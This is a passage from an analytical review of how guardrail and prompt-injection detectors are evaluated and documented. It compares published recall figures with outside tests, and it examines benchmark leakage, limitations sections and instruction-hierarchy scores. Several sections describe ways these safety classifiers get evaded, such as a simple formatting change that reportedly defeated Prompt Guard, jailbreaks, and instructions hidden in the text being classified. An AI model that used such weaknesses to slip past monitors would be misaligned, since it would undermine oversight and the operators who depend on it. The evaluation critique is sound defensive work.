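Before Meta published the 21.2% figure, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, estimated how much recall Prompt Guard loses at a low false positive rate. They ran it on about 24,000 prompts, a mix of injection attacks and ordinary use. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 2.9%. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 lowered the false positive rate to about 1% and recall to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71.4% recall for indirect injections at a similar false positive rate.

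That comparison may be unfair to Meta. Jacob and colleagues seem to have counted an attack as caught only if Prompt Guard labelled it an injection, whereas Meta accepted either of the tool's two attack labels. According to the 2024 card, an injection that uses a jailbreak technique gets the jailbreak label, so Prompt Guard may have labelled some of the "missed" attacks as jailbreaks. Jacob and colleagues were also presenting their own detector, which they had trained on another part of the same benchmark and which caught 94.8% of attacks at the 1% rate. Still, their low figure for Prompt Guard is closer to the one Meta later published than to any on the 2024 card.

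Their results also show that the ranking of detectors depends on the metric. Prompt Guard had the highest AUC of the five existing detectors they tested, at 0.874, while a rival named InjecGuard had 0.765. But at a false positive rate of 1%, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and Prompt Guard caught 12.8%. By choosing the metric, either developer could have published a truthful comparison that put its own tool ahead.

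In Meta's model cards, the larger version 2 model has a headline recall of 97.5%, the same as version 1 had for unfamiliar jailbreaks in 2024. But the new figure is at a false positive rate of 1% and the old one was at 3.9%, so a reader who compared only the recalls would wrongly conclude that nothing had improved.

### What Meta declared and what it dropped

The version 2 card includes a summary of changes from version 1, which covers the model but not the tests.

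| Change from the 2024 card to the 2025 card | Did Meta declare it? |
|---|---|
| No separate label for injections | Yes, with a reason |
| Better resistance to manipulated formatting | Yes |
| Recall at a fixed false positive rate of 1% | Stated, but not as a change |
| A new private benchmark | Stated, but not as a change |
| No results on data from the training sources | No |
| No results on the CyberSecEval injections | No |
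| No recall figures for several languages | No |

The first two rows would pass COMPare's rule on declared changes. The rule doesn't strictly apply to the others, because Meta never promised to repeat its 2024 tests. For readers of a later card, the earlier card is only the closest available substitute for a plan.

Some of the undeclared changes made the results more informative. A fixed false positive rate makes the three models on the 2025 card directly comparable. Meta also gave up its most flattering numbers by dropping the data from the training sources. These changes suggest that Meta was not only trying to make Prompt Guard look good, although a low score for version 1 also makes version 2 look like a bigger advance.

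For the smaller version 2 model, Meta gives only a multilingual AUC of 0.942, without recall figures for other languages. That AUC is compatible with any recall from zero to about 95% at a false positive rate of 1%, so a buyer with a strict limit on false alarms can learn almost nothing from it.

Meta's removal of the indirect injection test is harder to judge, because the test had produced the lowest recall on the 2024 card but Meta also had a good reason to drop it. Version 1 had an "injection" label for any out-of-place instruction, an objective that Meta says it found "too broad to be useful". Version 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so a test full of subtler ones would measure something the tool is no longer designed to do. Meta also added a test in AgentDojo, an environment for testing attacks on AI agents. The larger version 2 model prevented 81.2% of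 attacks there and version 1 prevented 67.6%, each with a 3% reduction in the agent's usefulness.

In 2024, Meta recommended version 1's injection label for filtering web pages and other third-party text, giving the example of a page that asks the model to recommend one product over all others. That request doesn't explicitly override any instructions, so it seems to fall outside version 2's scope. Yet Meta's documentation calls version 2 a "drop-in replacement" for version 1 "for all use cases", and further down the same page it mentions the missing label as a simplification. A developer who had relied on the label and followed the advice to migrate would have lost a function, with no test result to show how much it mattered.

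### A generic limitation and a specific weakness

The 2024 card lists two generic limitations. One is that Prompt Guard "is not immune to adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed with the tool in mind. The other is that some attacks are too specific to an application for a single model to capture.

Soon after the release, SC Media reported that researchers at the security company Robust Intelligence had used a simple formatting change to cut the tool's detection rate on 450 malicious prompts from 100% to 0.2%. The warning about adaptive attacks was true and arguably covered this, but buyers could not have learned from it that so small a change could defeat the tool almost completely. They also could not have tested the warning, because it didn't specify which conditions would reduce detection or by how much.

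This doesn't show that Meta held anything back. The 2024 card lists data from Meta's own attacks on earlier versions of the model among the training material. Meta published no results from those attacks, and nothing in the public documents suggests that it had found this weakness. Outsiders can't tell from an omission of this kind whether the developer knew about the problem.

Meta reportedly acknowledged the problem, and the 2025 card lists a change meant to mitigate attacks of this type among the new version's improvements. The limitations section still has the general warning about attacks designed to bypass the tool. The card gives no recall figure on manipulated text for either version, so readers can't tell how bad the weakness was or how well the new version handles it.

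### Inflated scores that nobody chose

A developer can publish an inflated score without picking it from several results. Fomin (2026) shows this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with simple classifiers that use the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a prompt. The classifiers were trained on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of which were malicious.

Fomin first tested the classifiers in the usual way, by shuffling the prompts, splitting them into five parts, and testing on each part after training on the other four. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset after training only on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. The chance of ranking a random harmless prompt above a random attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

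Classifiers built on four different language models had nearly identical AUCs, between 0.996 and 0.999, when the training and test data came from the same sources. When whole datasets were held out for testing, the AUCs ranged from 0.829 to 0.920. Results from the usual shared-source test therefore overstated the performance of all four classifiers and obscured the differences between them.

The likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Some of the datasets were entirely malicious and others entirely harmless. One harmless dataset consisted of emails from the company Enron, and a classifier that recognises Enron emails gets them all right without learning anything about attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier on the same internal numbers to name the source of each prompt, and it was right 89% of the time.

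This can't be the whole explanation. On one dataset that was half malicious and half harmless, where recognising the source doesn't reveal the label, accuracy still fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Fomin also identified 14 features that seemed to work as shortcuts of this kind, but removing them barely changed the AUC, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. The fall in AUC may also be slightly exaggerated, because a different classifier scores each held-out dataset. The scores may not be on quite the same scale, and pooling them would then lower the AUC. But accuracy on individual datasets doesn't involve pooling, and it fell by 1 to 25 percentage points on all six that Fomin could compare.

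A trial registry would not catch scores inflated by drawing the test data from the same sources as the training data. A developer could follow textbook practice by shuffling the data and setting a fifth of it aside, register that plan in advance, stick to it and report everything, and the published score would still be too high. Readers need to know where the test data came from. Meta's 2024 model card makes this clear by separating data from the training sources from unfamiliar data. The false positive rate was 0.4% on the jailbreak set from the training sources and 3.9% on the unfamiliar one.

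Fomin also ran Prompt Guard 2 on the same collection. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts, but it caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of indirect injections, far below the 97.5% on Meta's card for the larger model. Part of the difference comes from the stricter operating point. Fomin also works at the security company Zenity and was comparing the tool with the paper's own classifier. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* reports similarly uneven results for version 2, with a recall of 97.3% on one public dataset and an F1 of 0.24 on another. A recall figure for this tool means very little without the name of the test set, and the test set behind Meta's own figure is private.

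### The advantage of a home-made test set

HiveTraceLab released HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a guardrail for Russian and English, in September 2026. Oblakov and colleagues compared it with 34 other guardrails on 19 groups of benchmarks. Sixteen of the groups are public, and the team assembled the other three. Each guardrail gets a score between 0 and 1 in every group, and its overall score is the geometric mean of those 19 scores (the nineteenth root of their product).

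| Guardrail | All 19 groups | The 16 public groups |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 0.7641 | 0.7467 |
| SingGuard-2B | 0.7552 | 0.7425 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.7432 | 0.7153 |
| Shieldstral 1.0 3B | 0.7420 | 0.7281 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 0.7379 | 0.7369 |

Two rivals score higher than HiveTraceGuard-Pro on all 19 groups, and four do on the 16 public ones. The shift is modest, and part of it comes from a near tie with Shieldstral that the authors say should not be treated as stable. But all five models score lower when the three in-house groups are excluded, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro's score falls the most.

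A team can get this advantage without cheating, because it writes tests for the problem it set out to solve, in this case Russian attacks and disguised Russian text, and carries the same assumptions into its training data. Oblakov and colleagues report that on one type of disguised text, an earlier build missed 67.5% of harmful requests, partly because the disguise in the training data differed in a few details from the one in the test. After the team made the two match and rebalanced the training data, the released model missed 12.5%. They note that the builds also differed in other ways, so the matching may not explain all of the improvement. Still, some of it probably comes from learning the test's version of the disguise, which an attacker has no reason to use.

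The method of combining scores also affects the results, because a geometric mean is close to zero if any one of the scores is. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model gets an overall score of 0.0006 in this comparison, which would be very poor for a general-purpose guardrail but here mostly reflects a mismatch between the tool and the metric. Many of the groups test for harmful content, whereas Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to look only for attempts to override instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

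The team's best single result is a recall of 99.9% on Russian prompt injections, with 4 misses in 4,417 attacks. The team also reports that at least 27.1% of that test set overlaps with the training data, because both drew on the same repository. For other benchmarks, the overlap was 21.3% for the English prompts in Aegis 2.0, 10.0% for the attacks in S-Eval, and 3.2% for ToxicChat. When the team rescored the model without the overlapping texts, the largest change was a fall in S-Eval recall from 0.806 to 0.784.

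With only four misses in the Russian set, removing texts can't change the recall much in either direction, so this result offers little reassurance. The model might also have done worse on the remaining attacks if it had never seen similar texts. The authors likewise say that the 99.9% is not an independent estimate of how the model would do on new attacks. They add that their scan couldn't detect overlap through translation, so the very low overlap it found for an English version of the same test proves little.

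Oblakov and colleagues also come closer than the other developers discussed here to fixing a test in advance. They used three of their test sets to help decide which builds to keep, and didn't record how often they consulted them. They reserved a fourth set before development began and ran the finished model on it once. The model missed 9.0% of the attacks, slightly better than on their main development set. But it wrongly flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies, or 56%, compared with 4.3% and 19.3% in two of the development sets. The reserved replies were unusual because they all came from role-play, so the difference doesn't measure how much repeated use of the other sets inflated the model's scores. But it shows that the development figures could badly mislead someone whose traffic looked different. Readers have to take the developers' word that they reserved the set beforehand and used it once,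 which a dated public registration would have settled.

This release is well reported by COMPare's standard. The abstract gives the result on the public groups and the largest overlap. The paper states, without giving a reason, that its detailed tables omit one category of content. The totals include that category. The release does not include the training data, the home-made test sets or the evaluation code, so an outsider with the weights can check the model on the public benchmarks, but not on the three groups that lift it from fifth place to third.

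### When a rerun gives a different score

Reruns sometimes fail to match a published figure even when the test set is public. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested several existing guardrails, including Nvidia's NemoGuard, for comparison with their own. They reproduced all of NemoGuard's published scores except its F1 on the WildGuard test set, which its developers had reported as 77.5 and they measured as 64.5.

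Hoover and colleagues looked at the outputs and found a mundane explanation for the 13-point gap, which is large enough to look suspicious. NemoGuard can judge both the user's message and the AI system's reply, but in a number of cases it gave a verdict only on the message, while the test scored the verdict on the reply. Their instructions to the model may have contributed, since they had added a category for policy violations to its usual list.

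Someone scoring a guardrail can count a missing verdict as an error, leave the text out, or run the model again. Trial researchers face a similar choice when patients drop out, and the method they choose can change the result. Oblakov and colleagues left out texts with missing verdicts when they compared their 35 guardrails, and they acknowledge that this can raise a score but never lower it. In the worst case, a guardrail gave no usable verdict on 421 of 1,709 texts and was scored only on the rest. A developer and an outsider who handle missing verdicts differently could honestly report quite different scores for the same model on the same test.

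Chance may also have contributed to the 13-point gap. Hoover and colleagues ran NemoGuard on WildGuard three times, and its F1 had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, compared with 0.07 for their own largest model. The gap is less than twice NemoGuard's standard deviation, so a single lucky run could explain much of it, as could picking the best of several runs. The published score is not enough to tell which happened, but NemoGuard's other scores all held up, which would be unexpected if its developers had routinely picked their best runs.

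## What limitations sections say

Most model cards have no limitations section, and the sections that do exist are usually copied from another card or left as blank templates. The evidence comes mainly from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, which labels each model's description page a "model card" without checking its contents. Studies of the site cover all kinds of models and don't report results for guardrails separately, so guardrail developers may do better or worse than is normal in the field.

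### Counting the sections

In October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, searched the headings and text of those cards for keywords and found a limitations section in 17.4% of them and a training section in 74.3%. The researchers then used software to group sentences from the limitations sections by meaning, and named each group's theme by hand. They counted a section towards a theme if at least one of its sentences was in that group.

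| Theme | All filled-in limitations sections | Those on the 100 most-downloaded cards |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the data | 30.1% | 51.4% |
| Limits of the model | 27.2% | 54.0% |
| Disclaimers | 11.6% | 89.2% |

Disclaimers, such as a notice that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool, were the least common theme overall but by far the most common on the most popular cards. Only 39 of the top 100 cards had a limitations section, so the right-hand column is based on few examples. The left-hand column adds up to 69%, so at least 31% of the sections contained none of the three themes. One likely reason is that this kind of software leaves out sentences that don't resemble enough others.

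The result depends heavily on what a study counts. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues randomly sampled 378 cards from the same site three months earlier. They sorted the cards' sections by hand and compared them with the template that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. "Caveats and Recommendations", the part of the template closest to a limitations section, appeared in one card (0.3%). Developers who wrote about limitations evidently did so under other headings.

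In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) re-examined the October 2022 cards for copying. They found a section on risks or limitations in 17.3% of the cards, but 95% of those sections were exact duplicates, leaving 322 distinct texts. By July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 (14%) had such a section. In 52,983 of these, the section was still the site's unfilled default template. After the researchers also excluded sections that only referred to another card, 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, mentioned any risk.

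Copying the limitations section from an earlier model's card can be reasonable. Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, and the new model may well keep the original's weaknesses. But a copied section can't describe what the further training changed.

Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract and classify the risks that developers mentioned. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the mentions and technical failings 37%. Malicious use made up 4%, compared with 22% of the harms in a public database of AI incidents. The database draws on news reports, which probably cover fraud more readily than a model's everyday errors, so the gap may exaggerate how much developers overlook malicious use.

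### Recent cards and technical reports

In smaller and more recent samples, more cards mention limitations, but few go into detail. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated 100 Hugging Face cards on eleven topics, marking each topic as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and test metrics. Many mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth, and about 65% mentioned safety tests, again often superficially.

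The same team built an automatic scoring system in which a search tool collects public documents about a model and three language models vote on how fully the documents cover each topic. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The system has no item for limitations. It gives points for publishing information on topics such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, so a developer could get full marks without a limitations section.

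Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had safety-specific fields. The researchers say these fields often relied on broad disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had tested for it or when it happened. They give an example of this but no count, and they had a reason to stress the gaps because they were arguing for a new safety template.

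They also counted safety-related keywords on each card. The number varied by developer and was almost unrelated to downloads. Popularity therefore doesn't seem to put much pressure on developers to document risks, at least among models that are already popular.

Fuller cards may still attract users. Liang and colleagues tested this by writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. In the first batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while downloads of similar models without new cards didn't change significantly. In the second batch of 26 models, the new cards made no clear difference. The cards covered everything from training to intended use, so the experiment can't show whether admitting limitations attracts users or puts them off.

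Two other recent counts are harder to use. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards had something on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse, but the sample is small and the category is broad. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examines machine-readable inventories of what goes into a model. These listed technical limitations for 16.7% of about 98,000 models but an intended use for none, whereas Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found an intended-use section on about half of the cards they studied. The software that compiled the inventories evidently missed much of the text, so 16.7% is probably too low.

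Technical reports have more room than model cards for test results, but most contain only the developer's own tests. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, studied a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight language models. Eight included a third-party evaluation. In 22, the developers copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and in eight they reran the rival models under one set-up. Copied scores are risky because two teams can get quite different results for the same model on the same test, as happened with NemoGuard.

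Two language models coded Türkoğlu's sample independently and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that each supporting quotation appeared in the report, but no human had checked the coding. Only 12 of the 40 reports date from 2025 or 2026, so the figures describe several years of practice. The study didn't look at limitations sections.

### Presence and quality

These counts can't show whether a stated limitation is true or whether the developer knew of others. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) first tried to judge how accurately and clearly each card described its model. Because raters disagreed, the researchers instead wrote 22 yes-or-no questions about whether a card contained certain information.

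Even these questions were hard to answer consistently. In a trial on 15 cards, the raters' agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers clarified the three most disputed questions, agreement on those reached 0.73. One researcher then rated all 132 documents, 30 of which were ordinary descriptions that didn't claim to be model cards.

Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% of the documents named uses that the model was unsuitable for. Ethics or bias came up in 35%, but fewer than 10% gave any supporting measurements. On this topic, one company said only that it had "attempted to avoid bias and other ethical risks" by leaving out demographic data, which counted as a "yes" just as a careful analysis would have.

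### Limitations in scientific papers

Scientific papers can help show whether requiring a limitations section helps. For decades, medical journals have encouraged authors to discuss limitations. *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles*, a 2024 study protocol, traces the advice to shared requirements that journal editors published in 1991.

Many scientific papers don't acknowledge their limitations. In *Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature* (2007), John Ioannidis examined 400 articles published in 2005 in highly cited journals. According to a summary by The Embassy of Good Science, a website on research integrity, 17% used the word "limitation", "caveat" or "caution", and none mentioned a limitation that affected its conclusions. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (2013), by ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues, covered 300 biomedical papers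 from 30 journals and found that 81 (27%) acknowledged no limitations. The second result looks much better, probably in part because an author can acknowledge a limitation without using any of Ioannidis's three words.

In *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012) suggest that authors weigh complete honesty against the risk that a journal will reject the paper. They also complain that too few papers explain how a limitation could have changed the findings. A sentence such as "our sample was small" is of little use to readers who can't tell whether the result would hold in a larger sample.

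Since late 2022, the main computational linguistics conferences have required a limitations section in every accepted paper. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify what the limitations sections of 16,067 papers from 2020 to 2025 contained. Before the rule, fewer than 10% of papers had such a section. At the first conference under the rule, 97.8% did, and by late 2025 all did.

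Authors also listed more kinds of limitation, with the average rising from 1.6 per section at one conference in 2020 to 3.0 at another in 2025. The median length stayed at about 140 words, so the average space for each kind fell from roughly 87 words to 46. The early authors wrote these sections voluntarily and may have had more to say, so the rule didn't necessarily cause the thinner treatment.

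Statements about scope grew the most, from about 30% of sections in 2020 to more than 65% in 2025. For example, a section might say that the authors tested only certain models and that their findings might not apply to larger ones. These limitations are easy to admit because readers can already see which models the paper tested. The main reason to want a limitations section from the people who did the work is that they can also reveal limitations readers would struggle to find themselves. *LimGen* (2024) examined 60 papers and found that in over half of them, the stated limitation was not easy to work out from the rest of the text.

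Thaeprasit and colleagues also examined the passages directly before and after each limitation, excluding those that were limitations themselves. Plans for future work made up 40.2% of the passages that came after, compared with 32.8% expected if the order were random. Strong results made up 17.5% of the passages that came before, compared with an expected 11.8%. Both placements soften the admission, though the order alone can't show that authors intended this. In 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section that contained no limitations, and some of these sections offered only ideas for future research.

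Papers written entirely by employees of large companies were less likely to mention limits of scope than papers without company authors (56.6% against 63.6%). None of the other differences the researchers highlight between the two groups was statistically significant, so the data show little sign that companies disclose less. But the researchers note that their data captures "what is said rather than what is true".

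### From disclaimers to testable claims

Asking whether a test could disprove any claim in a limitations section is more useful than asking whether the section exists. The examples below go from least to most testable. The first four are from model cards that Liang and colleagues quote, and the last is from OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Type of statement | Example | Result that would refute it |
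|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "It should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool." | None, because it is an instruction to the user |
| True of almost any model | The model "may not generalize well for all use cases" | Good performance in every possible use |
| Broad condition | The training data is mostly biomedical, so "performance on other domains may be poorer" | Equally good performance on legal texts, news and other material |
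| Exact condition | The end of a text "longer than 1024 tokens may be excluded from the final summary" | Summaries that reliably include facts from beyond that point |
| Exact condition and size | On known jailbreaks, "gpt-oss-safeguard-20b underperforms gpt-oss-20b by 1-5 points" | A gap well outside that range when someone repeats the test |

Prompt Guard's warning about adaptive attacks belongs in the second row. The word "may" in the third and fourth rows partly protects the developer, since a good result would show the warning was unnecessary without strictly contradicting it.

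Bhat and colleagues praise a card in the fourth category, for an Nvidia model that detects people, bags and faces in images. Nvidia warns that the model may not perform as expected in dim light, or on objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden. The warnings don't include an error rate, but a buyer can still act on them by moving the cameras closer or adding lamps.

The last step, from an exact condition to a size, makes a guardrail's limitation much easier to check. Suppose a developer writes that its guardrail "may miss attacks in some languages". Almost no result could contradict that. If the developer writes instead that the guardrail catches 70% of the Swahili attacks in a named test set, an outsider can try it on 400 similar attacks. With a true recall of 70%, the standard error, a measure of how far the result would typically stray by chance, is:

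√(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

If the guardrail catches only 240 of the 400, or 60%, the shortfall is more than four standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. In that case, the developer has understated the weakness or used an easier set of attacks.

A specific limitation can still be trivial. The statement in the last row is precise and easy to test, but it concerns a use that OpenAI advises against. A developer could list many such limitations and still omit the weakness that matters most to buyers.

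### The two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's guardrail, gpt-oss-safeguard, comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b. Each model reads a policy written by the operator, reasons about it in words and labels the content. The report's limitations section would count as filled in under the criteria of any of the studies above. It opens with "There are two specific limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard", which are high running costs and lower accuracy than well-trained dedicated classifiers.

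Both limitations are useful to a buyer, and in the first OpenAI even recommends considering another kind of tool, but it quantifies neither. The report's accuracy tables compare gpt-oss-safeguard only with other general-purpose or reasoning models, so readers can't see how far it trails a dedicated classifier. OpenAI gives no processing times or costs either. After stating the second limitation, it describes its own workarounds. It uses smaller classifiers to choose what the slower model examines, and sometimes runs that model in the background. Thaeprasit and colleagues found the same pattern in scientific papers, where authors often follow a limitation with what they did about it.

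Just before the limitations section, OpenAI reports the accuracy figures most likely to alarm a buyer. In an internal test, it gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI presents this as a good result because its much larger general model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 43.2%. OpenAI's unreleased internal tool, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%.

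The model could score 46.3% and still get most single decisions right. If it is equally accurate on each policy and its errors are independent, its accuracy on one policy is the nth root of the score, where n is the number of policies. That is 68% for two policies, 86% for five and 93% for ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so buyers can't tell whether the model is mediocre or very good at applying a single one. The larger model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public test sets, but the report gives no recall or false positive rate for either.

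The decline in following higher-ranking instructions (those from the system or the developer) varies by model and test. The table compares each guardrail with the gpt-oss model that OpenAI trained further to make it. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | 120b: original | 120b: guardrail | 20b: original | 20b: guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system's instructions secret | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
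| Resisting a hijacking attempt | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Withholding a phrase, on the system's orders | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Withholding a password, on the system's orders | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Withholding a phrase, on the developer's orders | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Withholding a password, on the developer's orders | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

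The larger model got worse on four of the six tests and better on two, while the smaller model got worse on all six. OpenAI writes that explaining the decline will take more research. It also argues that the skill matters less in these models, because it doesn't recommend them for conversations with users.

That argument is only partly convincing. A guardrail may not converse with users, but it reads what they write, and an attacker can put instructions in that text. If the model followed those instructions instead of the operator's policy, it could mislabel the content. The tests above don't measure this, so the lower scores are a reason to investigate but don't prove that the guardrail fails this way.

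OpenAI's jailbreak tests have the same gap. They measured whether the models would produce harmful answers themselves when a user tried a known jailbreak in a chat. Compared with their original models, the larger guardrail did about as well or slightly better, and the smaller one did slightly worse. A buyer would instead want to know how often the guardrails label a disguised harmful text "safe". The report has no results on that, and its limitations section doesn't mention the omission.

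There is a good case that OpenAI was open about the falling scores. It published them in full, described the decline in plain words and warned repeatedly that the chat tests don't measure classification. The limitations section is part of the chapter on classification, so chat results would have been out of place there. OpenAI included the chat tests because anyone can download the models and use them as chatbots, and it wanted to check that this was safe.

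A sceptic would point out that both listed limitations follow from the design and that many buyers would expect them. A model that reasons in words will be slow, and a specialist will often beat a generalist. OpenAI also implied that the list was complete by announcing exactly two limitations, although its own report documents the decline in following instructions and the errors in the models' written reasoning.

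The first reading better explains where the results appear, since a company trying to hide the declines would hardly have printed them in a table. But that reading doesn't explain why a report on a guardrail has jailbreak results only for chat, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it ever tested the models on classifying disguised text.

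## Disclosed weaknesses compared with those outsiders find

No published study seems to have checked the limitation statements of a group of guardrails one by one against what outsiders later found. Medical researchers could make this kind of comparison because many trials have both a published paper and a fuller unpublished report. Three outside tests from 2025 are the nearest equivalent for guardrails. The tests measured weaknesses without examining whether the developers had admitted them, but for a few releases a reader can compare the results with the developers' own documents.

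### Three outside tests

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails from Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and others on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public collections, which developers may have used in training. Young wrote another 145 to test whether the guardrails did as well on prompts that could not have been in their training data. A program classified each guardrail's output as "refuse" or "allow".

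Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guardrails and two set-ups of a general-purpose model for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They used 100 openly dangerous prompts and 100 harmless ones, first as written and then altered in ways that might confuse a filter. Without the harmless prompts, a guardrail that flags anything unusual would look robust.

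The largest test is *GuardSet-X*, a benchmark also known as Poly-Guard, which Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used to compare 19 guardrails. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policies, including platforms' codes of conduct and government regulations. They then had language models write both text that broke the rules and safe text on the same topics, producing more than 100,000 examples in eight fields, such as finance, law and education.

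### A fall from 91.0% to 33.8%

Young's headline result is that Qwen3Guard-8B, a guardrail from Alibaba's Qwen Team, was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts and 33.8% accurate on the new ones. Young reports that every model did substantially worse on the new prompts, and concludes that benchmark scores may mislead buyers.

Accuracy, though, depends on both how many harmful prompts a guardrail catches and how many harmless ones it lets through. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 (93%) are harmful, compared with 800 of the 1,300 public ones (62%). A guardrail that passes nearly everything gets most of its correct answers from harmless prompts, so its accuracy will be lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful ones.

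Llama Guard 3 8B is a guardrail of this kind. Over all of Young's prompts, it caught 21.8% of the harmful ones and passed 97.3% of the harmless ones. If it had done exactly as well on the new prompts, its accuracy there would have been:

(135 × 21.8% + 10 × 97.3%) / 145 = 27.0%

It scored 24.8%, so nearly all of its 26-point fall comes from the mix. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of harmful prompts overall and passed 91.2% of harmless ones, which gives an expected score of 82.6%. It actually scored 33.8%, so the mix explains very little of its fall.

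| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Reported fall (points) | Expected accuracy, new prompts | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 83% | 49 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 79% | 37 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 78% | 31 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 27% | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58% | 7 |
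| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 51% | 1 |

The last column slightly understates the larger shortfalls because the overall rates include the new prompts. The underlying counts for Qwen3Guard let us separate the two sets. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful and 10 were harmless. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the 145 correctly, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the harmful ones. That is a recall of 29% to 36%, compared with about 90% on the public prompts.

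Young puts the margin of error for the new prompts at 8.2 percentage points. The shortfalls in the top three rows are far larger than that, but those in the bottom three could all be chance. The results therefore show that the three guardrails with the best public scores did much worse on Young's prompts than those scores would suggest, but not that every model does substantially worse on new prompts.

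### What counted as a miss

Qwen3Guard may have been right to pass some of the prompts it passed. The categories Young counts as harmful include some mild requests, such as a bereaved customer's plea for a late refund and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. Many operators would want a guardrail to let these through. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but their labels may not match the policy each guardrail enforces. Young published only a few examples from each category, so outsiders can't count the mild prompts.

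Qwen3Guard also has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. Young doesn't explain whether this counted as "refuse" or "allow", and the choice could greatly affect the results. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 8B model's F1 on one public test set is 91.4 if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 76.0 if it counts as safe. On another set, it is 68.8 if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 81.3 if it counts as safe. Borderline prompts are most likely to get this verdict, and many of Young's new prompts are borderline. If the program read "controversial" as "allow", part of the fall is due to the scoring.

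Missing verdicts probably also explain why Young's figures for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B conflict. Young writes that the model allowed 12.5% of harmful prompts, but the main results imply that it got about 50% of them wrong. The lower figure may cover only prompts that the model explicitly passed, while the higher one may also include those for which it gave no usable verdict. If so, the model's miss rate in a product would depend on what the operator does when no verdict arrives. Young also praised this model for holding up best on new prompts, but that result means less if the model often gave no answer on either the new prompts or the others.

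A smaller problem with the dataset is that Young's five listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445. The extra hundred are all harmless, and judging by figures elsewhere in the paper, Young seems to have left out the 100 harmless prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. That would not affect the calculation for the new prompts, but it is a reason to treat the finer details with some caution.

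Even a clean fall in recall could have more than one cause. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on some of the public prompts, as Young suspects, or the new prompts may be harder. Young describes the public prompts as openly harmful and the new ones as much less explicit. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need new prompts as explicit as the public ones. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove that test material leaked into the training data.

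### Robust in one test, fragile in another

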